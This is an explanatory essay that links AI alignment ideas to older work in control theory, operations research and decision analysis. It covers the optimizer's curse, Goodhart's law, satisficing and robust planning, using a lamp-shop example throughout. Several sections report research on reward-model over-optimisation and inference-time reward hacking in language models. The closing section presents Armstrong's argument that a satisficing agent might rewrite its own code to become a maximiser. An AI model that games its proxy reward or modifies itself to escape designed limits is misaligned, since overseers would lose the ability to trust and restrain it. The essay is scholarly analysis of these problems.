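# AI safety ideas with older counterparts in control theory, operations research and decision analysis

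## What did control theory, operations research and decision analysis study before AI safety?

Control theory, operations research and decision analysis are branches of engineering and applied mathematics that study how to choose actions well. Control engineers design devices that keep a machine or process behaving as intended. Operations researchers work out how an organisation should use its resources, and decision analysts advise people who must choose under uncertainty. All three took shape between the late 1930s and the 1960s. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend, is much younger, and several of its best-known proposals look much like earlier results from these fields. How deep the similarity goes depends partly on what problems the older fields were meant to solve and what counted as a solution.

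### Control theory

From 1745, millers could use a centrifugal governor to keep a windmill turning at constant speed. James Watt adapted it to the steam engine and patented the result in 1788, as Åström and Kumar recount in *Control* (2014), a survey of the field's history. The governor has two balls hanging from a spinning shaft. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve; when it runs too slowly, they drop and the valve opens. Engineers call the controlled system, here the engine, the *plant*, and the device that acts on it the *controller*. *Feedback* means that the controller's action depends on a measurement of what the plant is doing.

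Feedback let engineers build good systems from poor parts and hold them steady against disturbances. But if a governor corrects an engine's speed too late or too strongly, the speed overshoots and the swings grow. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1868 that the roots of an algebraic equation determine whether such swings die out. In 1927, Harold Black of Bell Labs invented a telephone amplifier that fed its output back to its input to cancel distortion. The patent took nine years, partly because the examiners did not believe that an amplifier with so much feedback could be stable. Harry Nyquist, who ran into instability while testing these amplifiers with Black, published a general test for stability in 1932.

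Governors, amplifiers and ship autopilots belonged to separate trades until the Second World War. Åström and Kumar date the emergence of a single field to 1940–1960. It was built on the theory of servomechanisms, powered devices that follow a command, like the motors that aim a gun turret. A solution in this tradition is a control law, a formula that turns measurements into actions, together with an argument that the loop stays stable. That argument is about a mathematical model of the controlled system, usually a simplified one, so engineers soon had to ask what happens when the model is wrong. According to Åström and Kumar, the first example of robust control was Hendrik Bode's amplifier designs, which tolerated large variations in the gain of their vacuum tubes.

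### Operations research

Gass and Assad, in *History of Operations Research* (2011), trace operations research to the late 1930s, when Royal Air Force officers and civilian scientists had to work out how to use newly developed radar to intercept enemy aircraft. The US Navy set up its own group in 1942, under the physicist Philip Morse, to improve the hunt for German submarines, according to *Time Line for Operations Research, On the Occasion of OR's 50th Anniversary* (2002), published by INFORMS, the profession's main association.

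INFORMS's *The Origins of OR* notes that much of wartime operations research consisted of gathering data and running basic statistics. Gass and Assad describe how the statistician Jack Youden persuaded the US Eighth Air Force to have every bomber in a formation release its bombs when the lead bombardier gave the command. Regulations forbade this, and no one knew why. After the change, the number of bombs on target rose by at least 1,000 per cent.

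The mathematics came after the war, when George Dantzig invented linear programming in 1947. It is a method for finding the best plan when linear formulas describe both the goal and the limits on the plan. Those limits, such as a budget or the capacity of a warehouse, are called *constraints*, and a plan that breaks one is ruled out however well it meets the goal.

The US military paid for much of this research and wanted rules that people could use, so a proof that a best plan exists would not have satisfied it without showing what the plan was. Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* describes the resulting standard at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where teams of economists and engineers designed rules for setting a factory's monthly output, workforce and stock. A middle manager had to be able to set up the rule in a few hours with a desk calculator, and a worker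 with no mathematical training had to be able to update it in five minutes, once a month.

Operations research overlapped with control theory in places. Simon, one of the Carnegie group, treated managing a factory's production rate as a servomechanism problem in *On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control* (1952).

### Decision analysis

Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, worked on submarine detection as an operations researcher in the late 1940s. In his memoir of the field, Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, complains that operations research drifted from elementary analysis of messy problems to advanced analysis of tidy ones. He moved to Harvard in 1957, where he met managers with the kind of messy problems that operations research had once studied. They had several conflicting aims and faced uncertainties about which no one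 could collect a statistical sample.

Raiffa and his colleague Robert Schlaifer concluded that analysts should ask experts for their judgements and turn these into probabilities. They tried this on design engineers and marketing specialists, many of them from DuPont and Ford. The experts were overconfident. Their ranges should have contained the true value half the time but did so only about a third of the time. Raiffa laid out most problems as a *decision tree*, a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur, with a payoff at the end of each path.

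He began teaching decision analysis under that name in 1964, and Ronald Howard of Stanford independently adopted the same name in 1966. The analyst makes the client's beliefs and preferences explicit, then derives advice from them. A person can therefore reject the recommendation before it is carried out, whereas a mechanical governor acts without human approval.

### The shared vocabulary, in a lamp shop

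Each evening, the owner of a lamp shop counts the lamps on the shelf and orders more, which arrive before the shop opens. On half of all days two customers come to buy a lamp, and on the other half six do. The owner makes £4 on each lamp sold and pays £1 to store each lamp left at closing.

The count on the shelf is the *state*, the order is the *action*, and the day's profit is the *reward*. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model that combines these with the probabilities p(s′, r | s, a) that action a in state s leads to the next state s′ and the reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. If Saturdays were busier, the state would have to include the day of the week.

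A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "restock to six lamps". This rule is also feedback, because the size of the order depends on the count. The ordering rule is the controller, and the shop with its customers is the plant. Sutton and Barto make the same translation in their textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In a footnote to the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they explain that they replace the engineers' terms "controller", "plant" and "control signal" with "agent", "environment" and "action" because a wider audience will understand these.

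The *objective* is what the owner wants the policy to maximise, here the average daily profit. Restocking to six earns £4 on a quiet day (two sales, four lamps stored) and £24 on a busy one, an average of £14. Restocking to four averages £11 and restocking to two earns £8 every day, so six is best. If the shelf held only five lamps, that limit would be a constraint, and the best possible average would be £12.50.

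Suppose the owner does not know how common busy days are, only that their share is between 10 and 60 per cent. That range is an *uncertainty set*, the collection of models under which a decision should work well. At 10 per cent, restocking to six averages £6, four averages £7 and two averages £8. An owner who follows *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome over the set is best, therefore stocks two lamps. With a lower limit of 30 per cent, the same rule picks six, so the choice depends on where the owner sets the limits of the range. *A Minimax Ordering Policy for the Infinite Stage Dynamic Inventory Problem* (1978) studies a harder case, in which the planner knows only the mean and variance of demand and the rest of the distribution may change from one period to the next. The paper treats the problem as a game against nature.

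The overview *The communities of sequential decision problems* traces MDPs to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s and lists control, operations research and reinforcement learning as separate communities. Matheson (2011), in *Ronald A. Howard*, credits Howard as a pioneer of both MDPs and decision analysis.

### What AI alignment asks

In the lamp shop, the objective was exactly what the owner wanted. Suppose instead that the owner hands the ordering to software that maximises the number of lamps sold. Restocking to six and restocking to a hundred score the same, because either way no customer leaves without a lamp. But at a hundred, the owner stores 96 lamps on an average night and loses £80 a day. The number of lamps sold is a *proxy objective*, a score that designers give a system to optimise but that only approximates what they want. Profit is the *true objective*. Researchers in AI alignment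 study how to get good behaviour from a system that optimises a proxy.

Sutton and Barto's textbook warns that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them even if that meant losing the game. The book advises rewarding only winning, which works in chess because the rules define a win. No rule defines a helpful answer from a chatbot, so developers train language models on stand-ins, such as a score learned from people's preferences between outputs. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) lists misspecified rewards among the open gaps in alignment research and argues that the field makes too little use of formal control theory.

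Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines, described the problem in general terms decades earlier. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) started from checkers programs that learned from records of past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Such a machine may act faster than its operators can follow, so even if they have a switch, they may not know until too late that they should use it. Wiener wrote that they therefore need to check, before they start the machine, whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

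Wiener, however, disliked worst-case reasoning. In John von Neumann's game theory, each player prepares for the opponent's best possible reply. According to Wiener, Nelson won at sea because he judged the continental fleets inexperienced and attacked boldly. Wiener thought that if Nelson had assumed a perfect enemy, he would have faced a long fight and might have lost.

Raiffa encountered the human version of the problem in the summer of 1964, when the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked largely for the US military, invited him to criticise the methods in its reports. He often found that the analysts had optimised the wrong function because they had paid too little attention to competing aims. He proposed modelling the client's several aims and the trade-offs between them, an approach he developed at length in his 1976 book with Ralph Keeney.

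### Borrowing, rediscovery and resemblance

*Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, describes a striking overlap between Wiener's article and the themes of the forum, which has a long-running interest in AI risk.

Sometimes the later writer *borrows* and gives credit. Simon's paper on production control names servomechanism theory in its title. In *Turing Award 2025*, Chris Watkins recalls that, before he devised the reinforcement-learning method Q-learning, he was puzzled that a learning algorithm he admired had no theory behind it. He searched his company's library and found a 1962 book by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus, from which he learned about MDPs.

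*Rediscovery* means reaching substantially the same result as earlier work without drawing on it. In control theory, for example, Edward Routh published a general test for stability in 1877. Adolf Hurwitz, who did not know of Routh's test, published an equivalent one in 1895 using a different method. Textbooks now call it the Routh–Hurwitz criterion.

Other pairs share only a name. Klein explains that the Air Force planners who used the word "programming" in linear programming meant drawing up a schedule of actions, not writing code. The term "AI control" is more likely to mislead. In AI safety it usually refers to precautions meant to hold even if a model tries to subvert them, and most of that work does not use control theory's mathematics of feedback.

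To work out how an AI safety idea relates to an older counterpart, one can write both in the same notation, compare their assumptions and conclusions, and then check the newer work's references. A missing citation is only limited evidence that the newer idea arose independently, because someone who learned about Markov decision processes from Sutton and Barto has drawn on Bellman even without citing him.

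The table pairs each AI idea with its closest older counterpart. The dates are for early, prominent publications, and a shared row means only that the two ideas look alike.

| Idea in AI research | Date | Older counterpart | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over-optimisation of a proxy objective | 2016 | Winner's curse; optimizer's curse | 1971; 2006 |
| Satisficing AI agents | 2010s | Satisficing in the theory of organisations | 1955–56 |
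| Quantilizer | 2015–16 | Ordinal optimisation | 1992 |
| Pessimistic agent | 2020 | Maximin decision rules; robust MDPs | 1940s; 2005 |
| Safe exploration | 2010s | Dual control | 1960 |
| Robust objective | 2017–19 | Minimax stock ordering; H-infinity control | 1958; 1981–89 |
| Shield (safety filter) | 2017 | Supervisory control of discrete-event systems | 1987 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning; learning from human preferences | 2000; 2017 | Inverse optimal control; multi-attribute utility theory | 1964; 1976 |

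## Why does the option that scores best tend to disappoint?

The owner of the lamp shop has room for one new lamp and is choosing among ten. The owner estimates the weekly profit from each and stocks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that if the owner estimated the same lamp many times, the errors would average zero. The chosen lamp will still, on average, earn less than the owner estimated.

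When an owner ranks lamps by estimated profit, a lamp can come top because it is profitable, because the owner overestimated its profit, or both. Overestimating a lamp's profit makes it more likely to come top, so the top estimate is too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse*, by the decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006), gave this effect its name.

The proof is short. Write μᵢ for the true value of option i, Vᵢ for its estimate, and w for the option with the highest estimate. V_w is at least as high as every other estimate, so its average is at least as high as the average of any single Vᵢ, which is μᵢ. It is therefore at least as high as the largest true value. But the chosen option cannot be worth more than the largest true value, so

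E[V_w] ≥ max μᵢ ≥ E[μ_w]

The gap between the two ends is the expected disappointment. The argument holds even if the errors are not independent or do not follow a bell curve. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023), an operations research paper, derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting in machine learning, where a model that fits its training data best does worse on new data.

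Suppose that all N options are equally good and that the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's error is then the largest of the N errors, which averages 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. If the lamp estimates have a standard error of £10, the top-scoring of ten equally good lamps will on average look about £15 a week better than it is. For large N, the average error of the winner grows roughly as √(2 log N), so it keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

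The curse weakens when the true values differ, because a poor option needs a bigger error to score highest. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85. If their true values lie one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the best option scores highest 73 per cent of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54. A consultant had spotted an error in the result, and Smith and Winkler traced it to their simulation.

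The option with the highest estimate can still be the best choice, as it is in the lamp shop, where all the estimates are equally reliable. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is the forecast, which is too optimistic about the result.

### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea first became well known through auctions. In 1971 the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell published *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*, about companies bidding for the right to drill for oil. A tract holds the same amount of oil whoever wins it, but no one knows how much, so each company makes its own estimate. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win, but it is also the most likely to have overestimated. Economists call this the *winner's curse*.

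In the auction, many bidders estimate the same thing, whereas the shop owner estimates many things alone. In both cases, the largest of N errors causes the disappointment. The auction also involves strategy, because a bidder who understands the curse will bid below their own estimate and allow for a larger error when there are more rivals.

Harrison and March wrote about the single decision-maker's problem in a management journal in 1984. In the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser (2011) credits them with the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between a decision's actual and estimated value. Smith and Winkler cite the oil engineers and a 1974 finance note by K. C. Brown on the apparent bias in revenue estimates for investment projects. They brought the problem into decision analysis and offered a general remedy.

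Gelman recalls that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu published an overlapping analysis in 2007, working separately from Smith and Winkler. They studied decision trees, where the analyst picks the best-looking option at each of many branches and then averages over the branches, which overstates the value of the whole tree. He found that three papers had cited theirs in almost twenty years, and he suspects its title, *Evaluation of Multilevel Decision Trees*, was part of the reason.

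AI researchers had easy access to the idea. Muehlhauser quotes a passage on it from the 2009 edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. The passage gives the same expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error for three options, and about 2 for thirty.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with what the analyst knew beforehand, the *prior*. Suppose the true values of such options vary around a mean m with variance τ², and the estimation errors have variance σ². If both are normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives

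revised estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls every estimate towards m. Suppose similar lamps have earned £50 a week on average, with a standard deviation of £10, and the owner's estimates also have a standard error of £10. The fraction in brackets is then one half, so an estimate of £80 shrinks to £65. With a standard error of £20, the fraction is one fifth, and the same estimate shrinks to £56.

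If the prior and the error size are right, the curse disappears. The revised figure is the average true value of all the options that could have produced that estimate. The owner chooses using only the estimates, which the revision already takes into account, so picking the highest revised figure adds no bias.

Shrinkage corrects only the forecast when all the errors are the same size, but it can also change the choice when they differ. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate. The first is labelled 50, which is exact. The other nine labels are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. These nine boxes actually hold 45 coins each, so a person who takes the box labelled 60 gets five fewer coins than if they had taken the first box.

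The chooser has to shrink the unreliable labels more than the exact one, because shrinking all ten by the same fraction would leave 60 on top. The dice error has a variance of about 66, so someone who expects a box to hold 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, would cut 60 to about 49 and correctly take the exact box. Someone who assumes a standard deviation of 10 would cut it only to 54 and take the wrong one. The remedy therefore depends on the spread of the true values and the size of each error, which the chooser may not be able to work out from the estimates alone.

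Companies that run many similar experiments are in a good position to learn both. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a method of this kind at Meta. Their model gives the true effects a normal prior and lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments. It reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

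No such record exists for a decision without close precedents. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post was uneasy about the remedy because it was not obvious which prior to use.

### Goodhart's law and reward models

Most AI researchers approach the problem through *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. The *regressional* form arises whenever a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get players who are, on average, less outstanding at basketball than their height suggests. *Embedded Agency* calls this form the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes!"

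In the *extremal* form, which is harder, optimisation pushes the system into unusual situations where the correlation no longer holds. The other two forms are *causal*, where changing the proxy does not change the goal because the two only share a cause, and *adversarial*, where another agent manipulates the proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models. Developers train language models to score highly on a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the OpenAI researchers replaced them with the judgements of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and treated its score as the true or "gold" reward. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

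They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how hard they had optimised, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the distribution of answers moves away from the original model's. With d for its square root, the gold reward R followed

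- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy model. The gold reward rises at first, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score goes on rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a small one. A penalty on KL divergence, a common precaution, had the same effect in these experiments as stopping training early.

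One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the answer that a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it was an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, however. With 30,000 samples, the proxy's top answer was about a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's.

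For the regressional part of the effect, Gao and colleagues derive a formula for the expected gold reward given the proxy score. If the proxy's errors average zero, their formula is exactly the shrinkage formula above, with the proxy score in place of the estimate. They prove it in an appendix using standard properties of normal distributions. They cite work on Goodhart's law, overfitting and adversarial examples, but no decision-analysis work on the optimizer's curse.

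The formula also shows that the curse cannot explain a fall in the true reward. Suppose the true rewards and the proxy's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 answers then has an average proxy score of 3.55 and an average true reward of half that, 1.77. With 1,000 answers, the averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between score and reward grows, but so does the true reward. Gao and colleagues point out that regressional effects can never make the true reward fall under these assumptions, and they attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and go on rewarding length in answers that are already far too long.

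Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar curves for methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these curves too, with GPT-4's judgements of the answers used in place of the gold reward. Over-optimisation therefore persisted without an explicit proxy. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling as a case of the winner's curse, using an auction as their model. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases, which makes it easier to find where to stop.

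Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. They model the problem as a choice among independent, normally distributed rewards, so the √(2 log N) from the lamp example reappears in their proof. They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times as much data yields a modest improvement. The formula fitted well, though log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better in a few tests. The paper traces the worry about misspecified objectives to Wiener's 1960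 article and cites statistical work on selection bias, but not Smith and Winkler.

### Errors that the search seeks out

In the lamp shop, the errors don't depend on how the owner searches. A powerful optimiser can examine far more options, including strange ones that no one had in mind when designing the proxy. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a two-part bound on how much worse the chosen option can be than the best one. The first part is small if there is at least one good option that the proxy does not badly underrate. The second is the largest overestimate across all the options. A proxy that is accurate for almost every option can therefore still lead to a terrible choice, because a thorough search will find the exception. The shape of the errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang,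 2024) proves that long-tailed errors can make over-optimisation harmful instead of merely useless.

Some errors are systematic rather than random. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that covers only some of the things people care about, when all of those things compete for the same resources. It shows that if the optimisation converges, it drives everything missing from the proxy to its minimum. The ordering software that maximised lamp sales made the same kind of error when it ignored storage costs. Shrinking all its scores towards an average would have left the order for a hundred lamps ranked as high as before. To correct the ranking, the owner would have needed a prior that included storage costs, and an owner who had thought of those could have put them in the objective.

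### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer must put into a proxy reward to make it safe for an agent that optimises extremely well. In their model, the designer first fixes the proxy, then the agent learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward and the proxy are both "consequentialist", meaning that they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brings it about.

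The paper compares the agent's performance with two baselines. The first is the best a policy can do with no knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. For instance, a robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the performance of a fully informed agent that maximises an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues consider situations where the second is far worse, because a very capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary target. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V† set between the two baselines.

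Their main theorem says that an agent can reach the threshold only if

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here I is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues the unrelated objective. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins whose chances of heads are the two numbers in brackets, and it reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this average is highest. If p is small, most of the safe outcomes the designer specifies will be impossible, so the designer has to specify many more as fallbacks.

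How demanding this is depends heavily on the numbers. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p of one in a million, the bound is only about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The paper's example is a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. The paper suggests that describing one outcome, a complete record of future events, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. These figures illustrate scale and are not based on measurements.

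The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the rewards of others. This is unrealistic, since people who dislike one blackout will dislike a similar one. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that all have the same reward, but still assumes that the groups are independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could remain enormous, because similar outcomes are often attainable or unattainable together.

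A third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. It shows that however little information the designer can supply, optimising some proxy improves on the uninformed policy, provided the agent optimises only gently and stays close to that policy. The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies are in fact better than others. Gao and colleagues' curves, which rise and then fall, are consistent with this result.

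The paper cites work on Goodhart's law and on the economics of designing incentives for employees and other agents. It does not cite Capen and colleagues, Harrison and March, or Smith and Winkler, although its proof uses their remedy. In the appendix, Marklund and colleagues replace the proxy with the average true reward given the proxy, which is shrinkage with a perfectly correct prior. This replacement can only improve the agent's results, yet the bound still holds.

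The corrected proxy still leaves out evidence from the environment, which the agent also knows. In this model, the environment contains clues about the designer's wishes because uninformed behaviour tends to lead to acceptable outcomes. An agent that also used those clues, again with a correct prior, would do at least as well on average as the uninformed policy, since it could always choose that policy. The catastrophe therefore depends on the agent keeping its objective fixed while it learns about everything else. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers let the agent keep learning what people want from feedback, questions and the environment.

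## Does aiming for "good enough" prevent over-optimisation?

If a thorough search tends to find options that a proxy overrates, one precaution is to stop once an option is good enough. Herbert Simon, the Carnegie researcher who had treated factory production as a servomechanism problem, developed this idea as an account of how people choose. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected to the "economic man" of economic theory, who knows every option and its payoff and picks the best. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in situations of any complexity.

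Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, so they take the first one that is high enough. Simon called this threshold the *aspiration level*, a term he borrowed from psychology. It rises when satisfactory offers are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a seller who starts too high will still sell eventually. Simon also tried the approach on two chess positions. Sixteen moves could unfold in about 10²⁴ ways, but he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences because he looked for a good move instead of the best one. In a 1956 sequel about simple organisms looking for food, he called this kind of choice *satisficing*.

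Satisficing limits the optimizer's curse but doesn't remove it. Suppose again that lamps earn £50 a week on average, with a standard deviation of £10, and that the owner's estimates have a standard error of £10. An owner who looks at lamps in random order and stocks the first with an estimate of at least £65 will accept about one lamp in seven. The accepted lamps have an average estimate of £72 but earn an average of only £61, below the £65 target. This £11 gap stays the same no matter how many lamps are on the market, whereas an owner who picks the highest of 1,000 estimates faces an average gap of £23.

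This protection depends on checking the lamps in random order. If software sorts the 1,000 lamps by estimate and starts at the top, the first acceptable lamp is the one with the highest estimate, so satisficing picks the same lamp as maximising. People tend to think of ordinary options first, but a planning program may not. A program that samples answers from a language model and outputs the first to pass a threshold does check options in random order. It is a form of quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top few per cent of ordinary options.

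### Targets in operations research

Simon pointed out that linear programming already separates finding a plan that satisfies every constraint from finding the best such plan. A planner can add the target as another constraint and stop at the first plan that satisfies them all.

Often, though, whether a plan meets its target depends on chance. The operations researchers Abraham Charnes and William Cooper met this problem in the 1950s, when they and a colleague were scheduling heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972) that they first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game, but that the opponent's "clairvoyant malevolence" seemed wrong for weather. Company policy was to meet all demand, but cold spells had already made that impossible several times. They therefore wrote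 the policy as a *chance constraint*, a requirement that must hold with at least a stated probability. Charnes and Cooper presented the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959).

The owner of the lamp shop might require that on at least 90 per cent of days no customer leaves without a lamp. Half of all days are busy, so the owner would have to stock six lamps. If the requirement were 50 per cent, two would be enough.

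In 1963 Charnes and Cooper connected the method to Simon. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* compares three objectives: the highest expected value, the lowest variance, and the highest probability of reaching a target. The last is the *P-model*, and it chooses x to

maximise P(profit(x) ≥ τ), subject to P(x meets constraint i) ≥ αᵢ for every i

where τ is the target and each αᵢ is a required probability. According to Charnes and Kirby (1965), in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, people and firms often prefer a likely modest success to an unlikely large one, and the P-model was meant to represent this. They also warn that it usually has several optimal solutions, because exceeding the target earns nothing. With a target of £6 a day, the lamp shop's owner can restock to two, three or four lamps and be certain of reaching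 it. The average profits are £8, £9.50 and £11, but the P-model ranks the three equally. It rejects restocking to six, which has the highest average, because that earns only £4 on a quiet day.

Goal programming, which Charnes and Cooper also helped to develop, extends targets to several aims. The planner sets a target gᵢ for each aim and minimises the weighted sum of the shortfalls, Σ wᵢ max(0, gᵢ − fᵢ(x)), where fᵢ(x) is what plan x achieves on aim i. *Satisficing DEA models under chance constraints* later combined goal programming, the P-model and Simon's satisficing in a method for comparing how efficiently organisations use their resources.

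Goal programming can recommend a *dominated* plan, meaning that another plan does at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. Suppose the lamp shop's owner wants a daily average of at least £10 in profit and at most two customers leaving empty-handed. Restocking to four meets both targets, with a profit of £11 and one lost customer. Restocking to six earns £14 and loses no customers, but both plans have a shortfall of zero, so the method may return either.

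An operations researcher can fix this by searching further for a plan that no other plan dominates. This is clearly right for the lamp shop, because the owner wants more profit and fewer lost customers. But if the measurements are only proxies, the further search brings back the pressure towards extreme scores that the targets were meant to remove.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The P-model assumes that the planner knows the probabilities. Long, Sim and Zhou, in *Robust Satisficing* (2023), drop this assumption. Their decision-maker has an estimated distribution P̂ and a target τ that the decision would meet if the estimate were right. The best decision is the one whose shortfall grows most slowly as the truth moves away from the estimate. For an average profit, the method finds the decision x with the smallest κ ≥ 0 such that

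τ − E_P[profit(x)] ≤ κ × Δ(P, P̂) for every distribution P

where Δ measures the distance between two distributions. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023), which turns the idea into a learning algorithm, calls κ the *fragility* of the decision.

Suppose the lamp shop's owner believes that half of all days are busy, wants to average £10, and measures Δ as the change in the share of busy days. For each order that can reach £10, the worst case is that no day is busy, a change of 0.5. Restocking to six would then earn £4, which is £6 short, so κ is 6/0.5 = 12. For five lamps κ is 10, and for four it is 8. Restocking to two or three would miss £10 even if the owner is right. The method therefore picks four. With κ = 8, the average falls below £10 by at most 80p for every ten percentage points that the share of busy days falls below half.

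A maximin planner must instead choose a range of distributions to guard against, and *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) notes that the size of this range is hard to set and interpret. Managers usually find it easier to name a target. Long and colleagues tested their method on choosing investments and on planning stock across a network. They found that its solutions performed better on new data, which in their view alleviates the optimizer's curse. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) adapts the approach to limit how far a single outcome misses the target, whereas Long and colleagues limit the average miss. Info-gap theory, whose originality is disputed, also starts from a target and measures how much error a decision can tolerate and still meet it. *Robust Satisficing* cites Charnes and Cooper's 1959 paper.

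This robustness covers errors in the probabilities but not in the objective. If the ordering software's target is to sell an average of four lamps a day, restocking to a hundred is exactly as fragile as restocking to six, so the method does not rule it out.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

AI safety researchers took up satisficing as a possible way to restrain an agent that would otherwise pursue its goal without limit. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that the restraint might not last. His satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. A maximiser, which always takes the best action, achieves at least as much expected utility as an agent that sometimes settles for less. The satisficer can therefore reach its level by becoming a maximiser, and this may be the easiest way if it can rewrite its own code.

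One commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips. She enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so she expects 8.5, which is below her target. If she first turned herself into a maximiser, she would refuse the nine to get ten, so she would expect nine overall. Another commenter replied that she need not rewrite herself if she can commit to a whole strategy at the start. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer who can do so would already behave like a maximiser.

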